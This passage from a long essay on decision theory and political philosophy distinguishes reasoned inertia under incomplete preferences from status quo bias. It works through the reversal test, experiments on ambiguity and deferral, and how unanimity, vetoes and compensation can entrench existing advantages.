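When the uncertainty is about facts, another way to tell reasoned inertia from status quo bias is to see what someone does once the odds are known. Suppose the farmer with the new crop, which gains 6 in a wet season and loses 4 in a dry one, learns that the chance of a wet season is exactly 0.5. Planting is then worth 1 on average, so a farmer whose only difficulty was the unknown probability will plant, but one who gives losses 7/3 the weight of gains will not, because half of 6 is less than half of 4 × 7/3.

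### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias with a question rather than further offers. When someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, they ask whether lowering it would be bad too. Someone who answers yes should explain why the present value cannot be improved in either direction. If they cannot explain this, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

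A quantity such as average intelligence could take many values, and only a few of them are local optima, meaning values from which any small change makes things worse. It would be surprising if the present value happened to be one of them. This argument weakens as the proposed change gets larger, since a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum.

The article applies its argument mainly to people who object to the consequences of a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Most of them would also oppose lowering it. Bostrom and Ord examine several answers these people could give and find none sufficient for intelligence, though similar answers succeed in other cases. Evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. The United States may be right to keep its customary units even if the metric system is better, because switching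 would be expensive. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit.

The test therefore shifts the burden of proof but does not show that anyone is biased. Someone who opposes a change can also pass the test by favouring a change in the opposite direction. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may do this, because he opposes genetic enhancement and seems to want parents to have less control over their children's traits than they have now. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

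### Refusing to move in either direction

Incomplete preferences offer another answer to the test. Suppose a canal can carry between 0 and 10 units of water from B's valley to A's. A would like a flow of 10 and B would like a flow of 0. Each group's welfare falls by half the square of the distance between the actual flow and the one it would like. If *w* is the weight on A, the best flow is 10w, and raising the flow by one unit from *t* is worth

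10w − t − 0.5.

With a single weight, exactly one flow is best, and it would be a coincidence if the canal already carried it. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, every flow from 3 to 7 is best at some admissible weight. If the flow is now 5, raising it to 6 is worth −2.5 at *w* = 0.3 and +1.5 at *w* = 0.7. Lowering it to 4 is worth +1.5 at *w* = 0.3 and −2.5 at *w* = 0.7. A council that follows the inertia rule refuses both changes without believing that 5 is the best flow.

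The reversal test is for people who think both changes would be bad. The council thinks only that neither change is better than the status quo at every weight. An observer who hears someone refuse both changes should therefore ask whether that person thinks the changes are worse or just not better at every weight. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) note more generally in *Rational Choice in Context* that when options have no complete ranking, people can respond differently in different contexts without making a mistake.

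Anyone who fails the reversal test could use incompleteness as an excuse, but the excuse can be checked by imagining a different status quo. The range from 3 to 7 comes from the weights, so it should stay the same when the current flow changes. At a flow of 2, the council should agree to raise it to 3, which is worth at least 0.5, and at a flow of 8 it should agree to lower it to 7. A council that would also defend a current flow of 1 or 9 is favouring whatever it has. Similarly, opponents of raising intelligence who rely on incompleteness should be able to describe a lower level from which raising it would be an improvement.

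Surveys rarely include such questions. Bostrom and Ord report a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service that the first group had.

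Bostrom and Ord treat this as evidence of a strong bias, but customers who could not weigh blackouts against money would give the same answers. It would help to know whether customers with unreliable service would have refused more reliable service at the same price. If so, incomparability between blackouts and money could not explain their refusal.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) likewise treats some framing effects, in which a new description of the same options changes people's choices, as signs that they have no clear preference. This may be true of the disease problem, but the inertia rule would not explain why so many people changed their answer, because neither programme is already in place under either description.

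### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for people who answer the reversal test by pointing to the costs or risks of change. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount, and it seems clear that people should use it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that raising intelligence would have been good even without the poison.

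The story uses two ideas of the status quo, the current value of a quantity and what will happen if nobody intervenes. The therapy preserves the first, and leaving the water alone preserves the second. People who accept the therapy and reject the new poison have already weighed the risks and costs, so they cannot easily appeal to them again.

The argument is weaker when preferences are incomplete, as the canal example shows. Suppose the flow is 3 and silt is about to reduce it to 2. Opening a second gate would keep it at 3, which is worth +0.5 at *w* = 0.3 and +4.5 at *w* = 0.7, so the council opens the gate. Years later a flood is about to wash out the silt, and the flow will rise to 4 unless the council closes the gate. Closing it is worth +0.5 at *w* = 0.3 and −3.5 at *w* = 0.7, so the council leaves it open.

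These are the same two answers as in the poison story, yet the council need not agree that raising the flow from 3 to 4 would have been good at the start. That change is worth −0.5 at *w* = 0.3 and +3.5 at *w* = 0.7, so it is unranked. The council is consistent, because it can decline to go back to 3 without thinking that 4 is better. The double reversal test is fully effective only against people who think that going back would be worse. Most people would probably think so about poisoning the water, which is why the example is persuasive.

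### Gambles with known and unknown odds

In experiments, the clearest way to look for Bewley's kind of inertia is to vary whether people know the odds. People usually avoid ambiguous gambles, meaning those with unknown odds. But in Roca, Hogarth and Maule (2006), people who already held an ambiguous gamble preferred to keep it when offered one with known odds in exchange. This happened in three experiments, with and without real incentives, whether the experimenters assigned the first gamble or the participants determined it. Bewley's theory and loss aversion both predict this result, so it does not distinguish between them.

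Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, varied the odds of both gambles across four versions of an experiment with 143 students at New York University. Each student first made 15 choices between a fixed gamble, which paid $10 for a white chip and $4 for a black one, and various alternatives. The student was then given the fixed gamble and offered the chance to switch to each of the same alternatives. Choosing the fixed gamble more often after owning it would indicate status quo bias.

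A bag with known odds held 50 chips of each colour. For an ambiguous bag, the last two decimals of a stock market index at the time of payment set the number of white chips, so neither the students nor the experimenters could know it in advance.

| Owned gamble | Alternatives | Students | Rise in the probability of keeping the gamble | Bewley's theory predicts inertia? | Loss aversion predicts inertia? |
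|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 33 | 4 points, not significant | no | yes |
| Known odds | Ambiguous | 43 | 12 points | yes | yes |
| Ambiguous | Known odds | 31 | 10 points | yes | yes |
| Ambiguous | Ambiguous | 36 | 1 point, not significant | yes | yes |

Loss aversion fits two of the four results, and Bewley's theory fits all but the last row, where it predicts the most inertia. Suppose a student thinks that the share of white chips in each ambiguous bag could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and considers a gamble that pays $13 for white and $2 for black. Its expected payoff could be as low as $6.40. A student who owns the fixed gamble with known odds, worth $7, could lose up to $0.60 on average by switching. If the owned gamble is ambiguous too, it could be worth as much as $7.60, so the student could lose up to $1.20 on average. Bewley's theory therefore predicts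 that students would be more reluctant to switch in this case, but they were not.

Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people find options hard to compare when they are of different kinds, whether or not the odds are known. This fits other experiments, in which people usually ask for more money to give up a gamble than they would pay to get it, even if they know the odds, but show no such reluctance when exchanging one sum of money for another. If Maltz and Romagnoli are right, incomplete preferences may still explain the inertia, but a set of probabilities does not describe those preferences correctly. The effect was also modest, as students who owned one kind of gamble wanted about 5 or 6 per cent more in expected payoff before switching to the other kind.

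Sautua (2016), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, compared indecision and fear of regret as causes of inertia. Participants chose between two real gambles, one of which was the status quo, under conditions designed to isolate each cause. Inertia was large, and the two causes were equally important.

In a companion experiment, Sautua (2016, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*) asked 100 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose one of two similar gambles for a $10 prize, then offered them ten cents to switch. For 51 of them, the gambles were rolls of two ten-sided dice, each with an even chance of winning. The other 49 bet on the colour of a ball from one of two bags with unknown contents. Many people refused to switch in both groups, but more refused when the odds were unknown.

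Refusals in the dice group can't come from unranked probabilities, because both dice had the same known odds and switching paid ten cents more. Fear of regret is a more likely explanation. Bewley's theory does predict the additional refusals in the other group. However, an assistant had randomly drawn the number of red balls in each bag in front of the participants, so they could have worked out that each bag also gave them an even chance. Some may have refused because they did not do so.

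Another result counts against Bewley's theory. Participants could next choose to play both gambles for half the prize each. His theory predicts that anyone who had refused to switch would stick with the original gamble again. But people in the ambiguous group chose both gambles more often than those in the dice group, and the difference came from people who had just refused to switch.

These experiments also disagree about inertia between gambles of the same kind. Maltz and Romagnoli found no significant inertia, while Sautua found a good deal. Part of the reason may be the size of the payoff differences. Sautua's gambles differed only by ten cents, whereas the expected payoffs of Maltz and Romagnoli's alternatives rose in steps of 50 cents, which might hide a weak reluctance to switch.

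Inertia is not the only evidence that some people have incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl let people choose between a gamble with known odds and an ambiguous one, or leave the choice to a random device. About half of the participants behaved as if they had incomplete preferences with several probabilities in mind, and neither mistakes nor regret aversion could account for the pattern.

### Paying to put off a choice

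Another approach is to let people put off a choice for a fee. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments at the University of St Andrews in which people saw 26 menus of two to five headsets each. The headsets had similar prices but differed in ways that were hard to compare, such as a well-known brand against a wireless connection. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

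At the end, the experimenters picked one menu at random for each person, who had to make a final choice from it. One person in four received the chosen headset and some money, less any charges. In the first experiment, the initial sum was £7, deferring cost £1 and changing an earlier choice cost £4. In the second, the figures were £8, £0.50 and £6. People therefore had a reason to defer if they were unsure, but not if they already had a clear favourite.

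People who could defer generally made more consistent choices than people who could not. For most of those who sometimes deferred, a model with incomplete preferences explained their choices and deferrals better than utility maximization did. Among everyone who could defer, those who sometimes did also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire than those who never did.

Deferral alone does not prove that preferences are incomplete, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, people could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. The second experiment removed this reason, but people could still have deferred because they found choosing unpleasant.

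Indifference is a further complication. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who picked everything on a menu received one of the options at random, which gave people with a favourite a reason not to do so. The choices of 100 participants came close to utility maximization, and 83 of those 100 were indifferent between at least two options. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) addresses how to tell such indifference from incomplete preferences.

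Outside the laboratory, observers have much less evidence because they cannot choose which options people face. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that this makes incomplete preferences hard to test for. Checking whether choices fit such preferences is computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. Their toolkit compares models with complete and incomplete preferences on data from three existing experiments. A minister's record of a dozen decisions is unlikely to distinguish reasoned inertia from status quo bias unless it includes informative ones, such as a refusal of a reform that would have helped everyone.

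### Rational reasons for sticking with an arbitrary choice

*Choices without preferences*, a 2025 article in *Psychological Review*, gives a general account of why such behaviour can be rational. It divides the theory of rational choice into preferences, or which options are better than others, and implementation, or how to act on preferences that leave some options unranked. Under a conservative policy, a person keeps what they have when options are unranked. Under a "coherently arbitrary" policy, they may choose arbitrarily at first but then make later choices consistent with that one.

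The article applies this distinction to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. Psychologists usually attribute the effect to loss aversion in how people evaluate options. The article argues that conservatism in how people act on their preferences explains it better. Choices alone may not settle which explanation is right, since a loss factor of 7/3 and a range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7 predict the same choices. Asking people for their judgments could help. If loss aversion is the cause, mug owners should judge a mug more favorably relative to a chocolate bar than non-owners do. If conservatism is the cause, both groups should make the same judgment and differ only in whether they will trade.

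People who keep the status quo without reconsidering it have a different defence. In *Rational status quo*, Wang and Gilboa (2019) ask when such behaviour fits a fully rational model. They assume that an observer sees only whether someone keeps or changes the status quo, given a record of past cases. They find conditions under which the person acts as if comparing several theories, one of which is that the current choice is best. The person keeps the status quo as long as that theory makes the recorded cases more likely than any rival theory does.

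Suppose a farmer believes the present crop is the best choice if it fails in one year out of ten on average, but another crop would be better if it fails in three. After ten years with one failure, the probability of that exact sequence of good and bad years is about 0.039 at the lower failure rate and 0.012 at the higher, so the farmer keeps the crop. With two failures, the probabilities are about 0.0043 and 0.0052, so the farmer switches. A farmer acting from habit alone would keep the crop in both cases.

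This farmer changes crops as soon as a rival theory explains the record better. A farmer who follows Bewley's rule changes only if the new crop is better under every admissible probability, so he might need to see many more failures before changing. The defence also does not extend easily to the minister's welfare weights, because a record of past reforms can show how much A gained and B lost, but not how much those gains and losses should count.

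### Pensions and insurance

A famous case of inertia comes from TIAA-CREF, the pension scheme for American teachers and academics. For many years its members divided their contributions between a fund that held mainly bonds and loans and another that held shares, and they could change the division every year at no cost. Sautua recounts that almost half of the members originally split their contributions equally, and that changes from year to year were insignificant. More than half never changed the division during their careers.

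An inability to rank the options is a plausible explanation, because nobody knew the odds on shares and a member might not have been able to weigh growth against safety. But loss aversion, fear of regret, forgetting about the pension or a preference for an equal split would produce the same record. Sautua suggests that ambiguity may explain at least part of the pattern, though the records do not show how much.

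Maltz and Romagnoli cite studies that found similar behaviour in other retirement plans and in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Such studies can show that a default affects what people end up with. But when people with different defaults each keep their own, they show the same two-way resistance as the electricity customers, which does not reveal whether they compared the options and could not rank them or never compared them.

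Two tests would be more informative. If a reminder that gives no new information leads many members to switch, inattention was probably keeping them in place. An insurer could also offer the same cover, doctors and service at a lower premium. This offer involves no unranked trade-off, so people who know about it, can switch without effort and still refuse must have some other reason.

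## Checking whom the status quo favours

A minister may pass every test for status quo bias and still protect the same group year after year. Suppose three provinces accept weights on A from 0.3 to 0.7 and have the same five options, (0, 0) and Reforms 1 to 4. In the first, (0, 0) is in force, and the minister refuses Reform 2, (+6, −4), but adopts either Reform 1, (+4, −1), or Reform 3, (−1, +4). In the second, an earlier government with different values has already enacted Reform 2, and the present minister considers whether to replace it.

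| Move from Reform 2 to | Change for A, B | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−6, +4) | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Reform 1 | (−2, +3) | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Reform 3 | (−7, +8) | +3.5 | −2.5 |
| Reform 4 | (−10, +10) | +4.0 | −4.0 |

All four moves are unranked, so Reform 2 stays. The third province started with Reform 4, (−4, +6), and keeps it for the same kind of reason. Group A is ten units better off in the second province than in the third, and Group B is ten units worse off, although the two ministers have the same values and options.

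The rule is impartial between A and B. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 would be the same if the groups swapped names, and the rule protects B's advantage in the third province as much as A's in the second. But people in the second province have only one status quo, and keeping it benefits A.

Keeping the status quo protects an advantage regardless of how it was gained. Suppose that (0, 0) is in force and members of A seize a fishing ground from B. They fish it badly, so A gains four units while B loses six. The minister would not have approved the seizure, because it is worth −3 at *w* = 0.3. But returning the ground is a change of (−4, +6), the same as Reform 4, and it fails because it is worth −1 at *w* = 0.7. It would pass only if B had lost more than 7/3 times what A gained, or about 9.3 units. The minister can avoid this result by treating B's legal title as the status quo, but that doesn't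 help with the many old seizures that have since become lawful ownership.

The rule protects extreme inequality less. Suppose A and B share a total income of 100, and each group's welfare is the logarithm of its income, so an extra pound adds ten times as much welfare to a group with a tenth of the income. A small transfer from A to B passes if A's income is more than 7/3 times B's. If A starts with 90, a series of small transfers can bring it down to 70 but no further. If A starts with 30 to 70, no transfer passes in either direction.

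A single large transfer can do more. Moving to an equal split passes from a division of 90 and 10, with a lowest gain of 0.07, but fails from 80 and 20, with a lowest gain of −0.05, so only the more moderate inequality stays in place. With weights from 0.1 to 0.9, even the division of 90 and 10 would stay.

### One weighting is enough to block a change

Returning from Reform 2 to (0, 0) is worth 4 − 10*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 0.4. Suppose 99 of a panel's 100 evaluators set the weight on A at 0.3, which makes the return worth +1. If the last evaluator sets it at 0.5, the return is worth −1 by that weight, and the minister keeps Reform 2. That evaluator need not favour A, since a weight of 0.5 counts the groups equally.

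The same evaluator could not impose Reform 2 on a province where (0, 0) is in force, because the other 99 would block it. A veto helps only people who already have what they want. In the second province, the weightings that favour B can prevent A from taking much more but cannot restore what B has lost.

Political theorists have argued about vetoes mainly in voting. A unanimity rule gives each person a veto over change, and the inertia rule keeps the status quo unless every admissible weighting favours the change. The two rules give much the same results if the weights run from 0 to 1, while a range from 0.3 to 0.7 gives each group only a limited veto. The arguments about unanimity therefore apply more fully to inertia as the range widens.

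### The contractarian defence

Contractarians judge political arrangements by whether the people who live under them could agree to them. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, starts from the costs that people impose on one another. In one example, many people own land above the same oil pool, and each owner's drilling affects the others. An owner with unusually modern equipment has reason to support a common limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may choose ones that suit its own equipment and leave this owner with an uncompensated cost. Only a rule that requires everyone's agreement removes that risk completely.

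Requiring unanimity protects minorities, but Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend it for every decision, because bargaining until everyone agrees takes a lot of time and effort. People writing a constitution, who do not yet know which side they will be on, may therefore all agree to let majorities decide many later questions.

A second argument is that people have built their lives around the present rules. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan describes the status quo as a set of shared expectations. Owning land means expecting others not to use it in certain ways, and having them share that expectation. People need such expectations to plan. Buchanan wants predictability more than rigidity, so claims may still change as long as they do so under known rules. In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger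 and Vanberg (2021) quote a related remark from Buchanan's work with Geoffrey Brennan, that rules help people predict what others will do, so any change in the rules destroys information.

Buchanan also thought that anyone who wants to take something from people without their agreement must say who has the right to take it. "We start from here," he writes, but he denies that this is praise for the status quo. Almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement, but people disagree about which. Munger and Vanberg use this to challenge critics of unanimity, who need a "measuring stick" for judging whether a status quo is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such standard could exist independently of agreement.

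The minister cannot accept all of this last argument. A minister who adopts Reform 1 because it is better at every admissible weight imposes a loss of one unit on B without B's consent. That minister is already using the admissible set as a coarse measure, and so cannot claim, when the admissible weightings disagree, that all judgment without consent is illegitimate. The arguments from minority protection and from expectations still apply, since B's members can suffer from a badly judged reform and A's members may have planned around Reform 2.

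Buchanan did not expect every distribution to last. In his example, A and B would have 10 and 2 units under anarchy. They agree to disarm and get 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that anarchy would leave each with 6. A's larger share has become hard to defend, so A may accept 13 and 9 in return for more security.

Taken alone, that change of (−2, +2) fails the inertia test, with a lowest gain of −0.8. But the value of the status quo is a forecast, which should include the risk that the old agreement collapses. If that risk is one in four, keeping the old agreement is worth 12.75 to A and 6.75 to B on average. A new agreement that is sure to hold then benefits both groups and easily passes the test.

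This helps the disadvantaged only if they could cause trouble. If anarchy would still leave B with 2 units, A has no reason to give up anything, however unfair a division of 15 and 7 may be. Buchanan also concedes that people who control the government may think their advantages are secure and refuse to renegotiate.

### Unequal vetoes

Sen pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society can be Pareto efficient while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve. This happens when the only way to help the starving is to take from the rich. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), the political scientist Douglas Rae describes someone who owns 27 fur coats. If consent is required, the owner is entitled to keep the last coat even if giving it up would feed another person's sick child.

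The inertia rule handles the coat example better than unanimity does, at least when the range of admissible weightings is fairly narrow. Food for a sick child is surely worth more than 7/3 times as much as a twenty-seventh coat. Sen's objection therefore applies with full force only to an evaluator who admits nearly every weighting, perhaps out of a modesty about comparing people that favours the owner of the coats.

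Rae also argues that universal consent is logically impossible. Keeping a policy is as much a government's choice as changing it, so when people disagree, some of them must live under a policy they oppose. A unanimity rule requires the consent of those who would lose from a change, but not of those who lose from its absence. In the second province, nobody asks B's members whether they agree to four fewer units. Rae's argument refutes the claim that unanimity is the only rule that imposes nothing on people, but it does not make majority rule fair, since majority rule imposes decisions too.

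Brian Barry, whose *Political Argument* (1965) Rae cites, objected that people can use a veto to demand concessions for a change that does them no harm, and that a worthwhile project can fail because too many of them hold out. The inertia rule is less open to this if the minister works from forecasts of welfare, because no one then has a veto to bargain with. But members of a panel of evaluators can bargain if the minister lets them revise their weights after seeing a proposal. One of them may insist on a weight of 0.7 until a favoured group gets something.

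Munger and Vanberg separate two complaints that critics often conflate: that rules favouring the status quo treat alternatives unequally, and that they treat people unequally. Suppose a change requires a two-thirds majority, and three of five voters want it. The status quo stays. It would also stay if every voter's preference were reversed, so the rule does not treat the two options equally. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only simple majority rule treats two options equally, treats voters equally and always lets an extra vote break a tie.

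A rule that favours the status quo does not necessarily favour particular people. If nobody can foresee whom the status quo will suit, everyone has the same chance of benefiting from the veto. The objection that the rule favours some people over others becomes serious when the same group benefits each time, as landowners or the heirs of a former ruling class may.

*When Should the Majority Rule?*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, observes that institutions for restraining majorities often protect powerful groups. Outgoing authoritarian elites want insurance against elections, and the article cites research by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo which found that such elites helped design most of the world's democratic constitutions. The libertarian Murray Rothbard made a similar complaint. In a passage that the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes, he calls the unanimity rule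 a "fallacious support for the status quo", whatever that status quo may be.

Majority rule has risks too. As Schwartzberg notes in *Counting the Many*, people who lose under a supermajority rule complain of its bias towards the status quo, while people who think a majority has violated their rights often turn to such a rule for protection. A veto can protect its holders or entrench their privilege, depending largely on who they are and what they already have.

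### Choices that undermine themselves

*Stable and unstable choices* (2019), an article in *Economics and Philosophy*, argues that it is irrational to accept a theory under which choosing a maximal option can make that option no longer maximal. Some theories of distribution that give importance to the status quo allow this, and the article concludes that people should reject them.

Such a theory is easy to construct. Suppose society weights A and B equally but counts gains over the status quo twice and losses once. Reform 2 gives A six units and costs B four, so from (0, 0) it scores 12 − 4 = 8, and society should adopt it. Once Reform 2 is in force, going back gives B four units and costs A six. The return scores 8 − 6 = 2, so society should go back, even though it should then adopt Reform 2 again.

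Inertia avoids this as long as the minister discards every option that another available option beats. Whether one option beats another depends only on the weights, so an unbeaten option remains unbeaten when it becomes the status quo. The minister then has a further reason to keep it.

Some critics of inertia have more trouble meeting the condition than its defenders do. A minister who wanted to stop protecting the winners might reverse the presumption and leave the status quo for any option unranked against it. After adopting Reform 2, the minister would then have a reason to return to (0, 0), and once there, a reason to adopt Reform 2 again. So a remedy for entrenchment needs some standard other than opposing whatever is in force. But stability is only a weak reason to favour inertia, since Reform 2 and Reform 4 are equally stable in their provinces and cannot both be fair.

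### A fairer baseline

One such standard is a distribution that people would accept as a fair starting point, such as an equal division, regardless of what is actually in force. Suppose (0, 0) is fair. The minister in the second province then compares every option with (0, 0), finds that only Reforms 1 and 3 improve on it, and replaces Reform 2 with one of them. All three provinces now have the same choice.

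In practice, nobody can start again from a hypothetical baseline. Suppose that dismantling Reform 2 costs each group one unit. Reform 1 would then lead to (+3, −2) and Reform 3 to (−2, +3), and each has a lowest gain of −0.5 over (0, 0). Reform 2 does not beat (0, 0) either. Under the ordinary rule, the minister would therefore keep the status quo. But (0, 0) is not in force, and returning to it would lead to (−1, −1), so the minister needs another rule. Measuring from a fixed baseline also loses some of the protection against a harmful series of swaps.

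People must also agree on what is fair, but the minister adopted a range of weights because they disagreed about how to compare the groups. Appealing to the worst-off may not settle the disagreement. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that when people's preferences are incomplete, the evidence gives a range for each person's well-being rather than a single figure. Any complete ranking then depends on a moral choice about how to use the ranges. If A's well-being lies between 4 and 9 and B's between 5 and 7, A is worse off when we compare the lowest figures, but B is worse off when we compare the highest.

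### Weightings that defend privilege

The minister could instead keep the actual status quo and exclude the weightings that protect it without good reason. Moving from Reform 2 to Reform 1 is worth 3 − 5w, where w is the weight on A. If the highest admissible w fell from 0.7 to 0.59, the move would have positive value at every admissible weighting. Reform 1 would then replace Reform 2, but a return to (0, 0) would still fail.

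Economists call the removal of preferences that should not count "laundering". *Consistency between tastes and values* discusses it in connection with a consistency test that imagines everyone sharing one individual's tastes, and quotes John Rawls's view that principles of justice limit which satisfactions have value. The minister can test weightings in a similar way, by asking whoever defends a weight of 0.7 on A whether they would still defend it if A and B had changed places. Someone who wants a high weight on A only because A is ahead cannot say yes, but someone who wants it because A's members are ill or disabled can, as long as the swap moves the money and not the illness.

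This remedy gives the minister considerable power. The minister may be tempted to describe any inconvenient weighting as a defence of privilege, and B's supporters can be as self-interested as A's. The minister should therefore decide which weightings to exclude before seeing the proposals, and question weightings at both ends of the range in the same way.

### Defaults that expire

A time limit shifts the burden without changing any weights. If Reform 2 lapses after ten years and (0, 0) returns, renewing Reform 2 is a proposal, and it fails. In effect the veto passes from A to B on a known date, so A's members have time to adjust their plans.

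An expiry date also makes those affected reluctant to invest as it approaches, and it lets whoever decides what follows choose the next status quo. It can end a protection for the weak as easily as a privilege for the strong. The farmers with shallow wells, for example, would lose their protection when their pumping permits lapsed.

Legislators can also slow change without giving a minority a permanent veto. Schwartzberg favours letting a legislature amend a constitution by majority votes at two separate times, followed by ratification. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this manipulates majority rule so that it too favours the status quo, and adds that Schwartzberg accepts some such bias because people need to plan. The criticism is fair, but a delay gives the status quo a much smaller advantage than a veto does, because a patient majority can still make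 the change.

A right to leave could also replace the veto. Viktor Vanberg argues in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) that members of an association have prudent reasons to give up their vetoes over partial reforms of its constitution. If a reform harms them more than membership benefits them, they can still reject the whole arrangement by leaving. Vanberg regards states as a harder case, because people do not usually choose to join one. Leaving is also easiest for those with money and skills, so a right to leave may give A's members more bargaining power than B's.

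### Paying the losers

Compensation seems to avoid all these difficulties, because the winners from a reform can pay the losers until nobody objects. Buchanan and Tullock treat the unanimity test and the compensation test as the same. They illustrate this with a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. If the harm is real and bargaining costs nothing, some scheme must be acceptable to everyone, such as taxing the neighbours to help the factory's owners pay for cleaner equipment.

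The starting point still determines who pays. Suppose the smoke costs the neighbours 10 and the equipment costs 6. If the factory may pollute, the neighbours pay it between 6 and 10 to install the equipment. If they have a right to clean air, the factory buys the equipment because that is cheaper than paying them 10 to put up with the smoke. The air gets cleaner in both cases, but the neighbours are better off by at least 6 in the second.

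The inertia rule requires less compensation than unanimity does. Starting from (0, 0), Reform 2 leaves B four units worse off, so B would demand at least four before agreeing to it. Under weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the reform passes once A pays B more than 2.5. In the second province, however, Reform 1 can replace Reform 2 only if B, the group that lost from Reform 2, pays A more than 1.25 units. A payment just over that lets the province make the improvement, but the outcome is about (+5.25, −2.25), so A keeps most of its advantage.

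Many economists ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers. Munger and Vanberg explain that Buchanan insisted the winners actually pay, partly because an outside expert cannot know how much would be enough, and only each loser's own agreement can show it.

Actually paying compensation uses up resources, since taxes discourage work and officials must assess claims. In *Incomplete Social Contracts*, Aghion and Bolton (2003) study which decision rule people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their future position. They find that some form of majority voting is quite generally preferable to unanimity when compensating payments waste resources. The best rule balances protecting minorities against flexibility.

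Suppose two groups are nearly equal in size, and nobody knows which will have the majority. Under three quarters of future proposals, each member of the majority will gain 6 and each member of the minority will lose 4. Under the rest, the gain will be 4 and the loss 6. Majority rule passes them all, for an average gain of 0.5 per person per proposal.

Under unanimity, only proposals of the better kind can pass, and only if the majority fully compensates the minority. If nothing is lost in the payments, the average gain is 0.75, and unanimity is the better rule. If the majority must give up 1.25 units for each unit the minority receives, the average gain falls to 0.375, and majority rule is better. At 1.5 units, compensation would use up the whole gain, so unanimity blocks every proposal.

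If the waste is 1.25 and the majority pays just enough for each good proposal to pass, inertia with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 comes out at about 0.46, between the two rules. The width of the range therefore works rather like the size of the majority a constitution requires. But the calculation depends on a real veil of ignorance. Members of A who already enjoy Reform 2 know which side they are on, so they have no reason to accept a more flexible rule just to improve an average.

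### When people cannot price their losses

Compensation is even harder if people have incomplete preferences. The bands of valuations that Mandler describes also apply to public goods such as clean water. Suppose water quality can improve in ten steps, with the first costing 1 to provide, the second 2, and so on. Residents value each step at 3.5 when they gain it but 9.5 when they lose it.

At level 3, the next step would cost 4 and bring a benefit of 3.5, so it fails a cost-benefit test. At level 9, giving up the last step would save 9 and do harm worth 9.5, so that fails too. The test approves no change from any level between 3 and 9. Mandler calls this paralysis, and concludes in *The Trouble with Welfare Economics* (2025) that welfare economics becomes useless as a practical guide when so many policies count as efficient.

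According to Mandler, practical economists avoid this problem by using the smallest valuations that people report. In the example, they would value every step at 3.5 and cut quality from 9 to 3. This would save 39, but the residents would put their losses at 57. The method gives clear advice but is biased against public goods.

Bands also weaken Buchanan's reliance on agreement, because residents who refuse 8 for giving up a step may be unable to compare 8 with the step. A government that needs everyone to agree will therefore often have to pay the top of each band.

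Mandler's remedy does not rely on preferences. Under the "availability test" in *Welfare and Policymaking* (2025), a policy change passes if everyone can still afford whatever they bought before. Mandler argues that nobody can legitimately object to a change that passes, even though it may not make people better off.

Suppose a household earns 100 and buys 20 loaves at 2 each and 60 units of other goods at 1 each. A trade agreement then lowers the price of bread to 1.5 and the household's wages to 85. Its old purchases now cost 90, so a grant of 5 is enough to pass the test. The government needs to know only what the household bought and what it can now earn. The household is free to spend the money differently.

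If such grants are not feasible, Mandler suggests that the government limit the changes in relative prices that households face, while firms still face prices that encourage efficient production. Either policy could let an economy gain from trade or new technology without ruining the people whose skills or industries lose value. The costs fall on the public budget, and the grants may be larger than necessary, since someone who easily switches from bread to rice may need less than the full price of the old basket.

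The test would let a government change many arrangements that the inertia rule would freeze, because a household's inability to rank its new position against its old one no longer blocks a change. It does much less for people who started with little, because it preserves what each family could already afford, whether that was only bread or the running of a yacht. Young people who have not yet bought or sold anything have no earlier trades to preserve.

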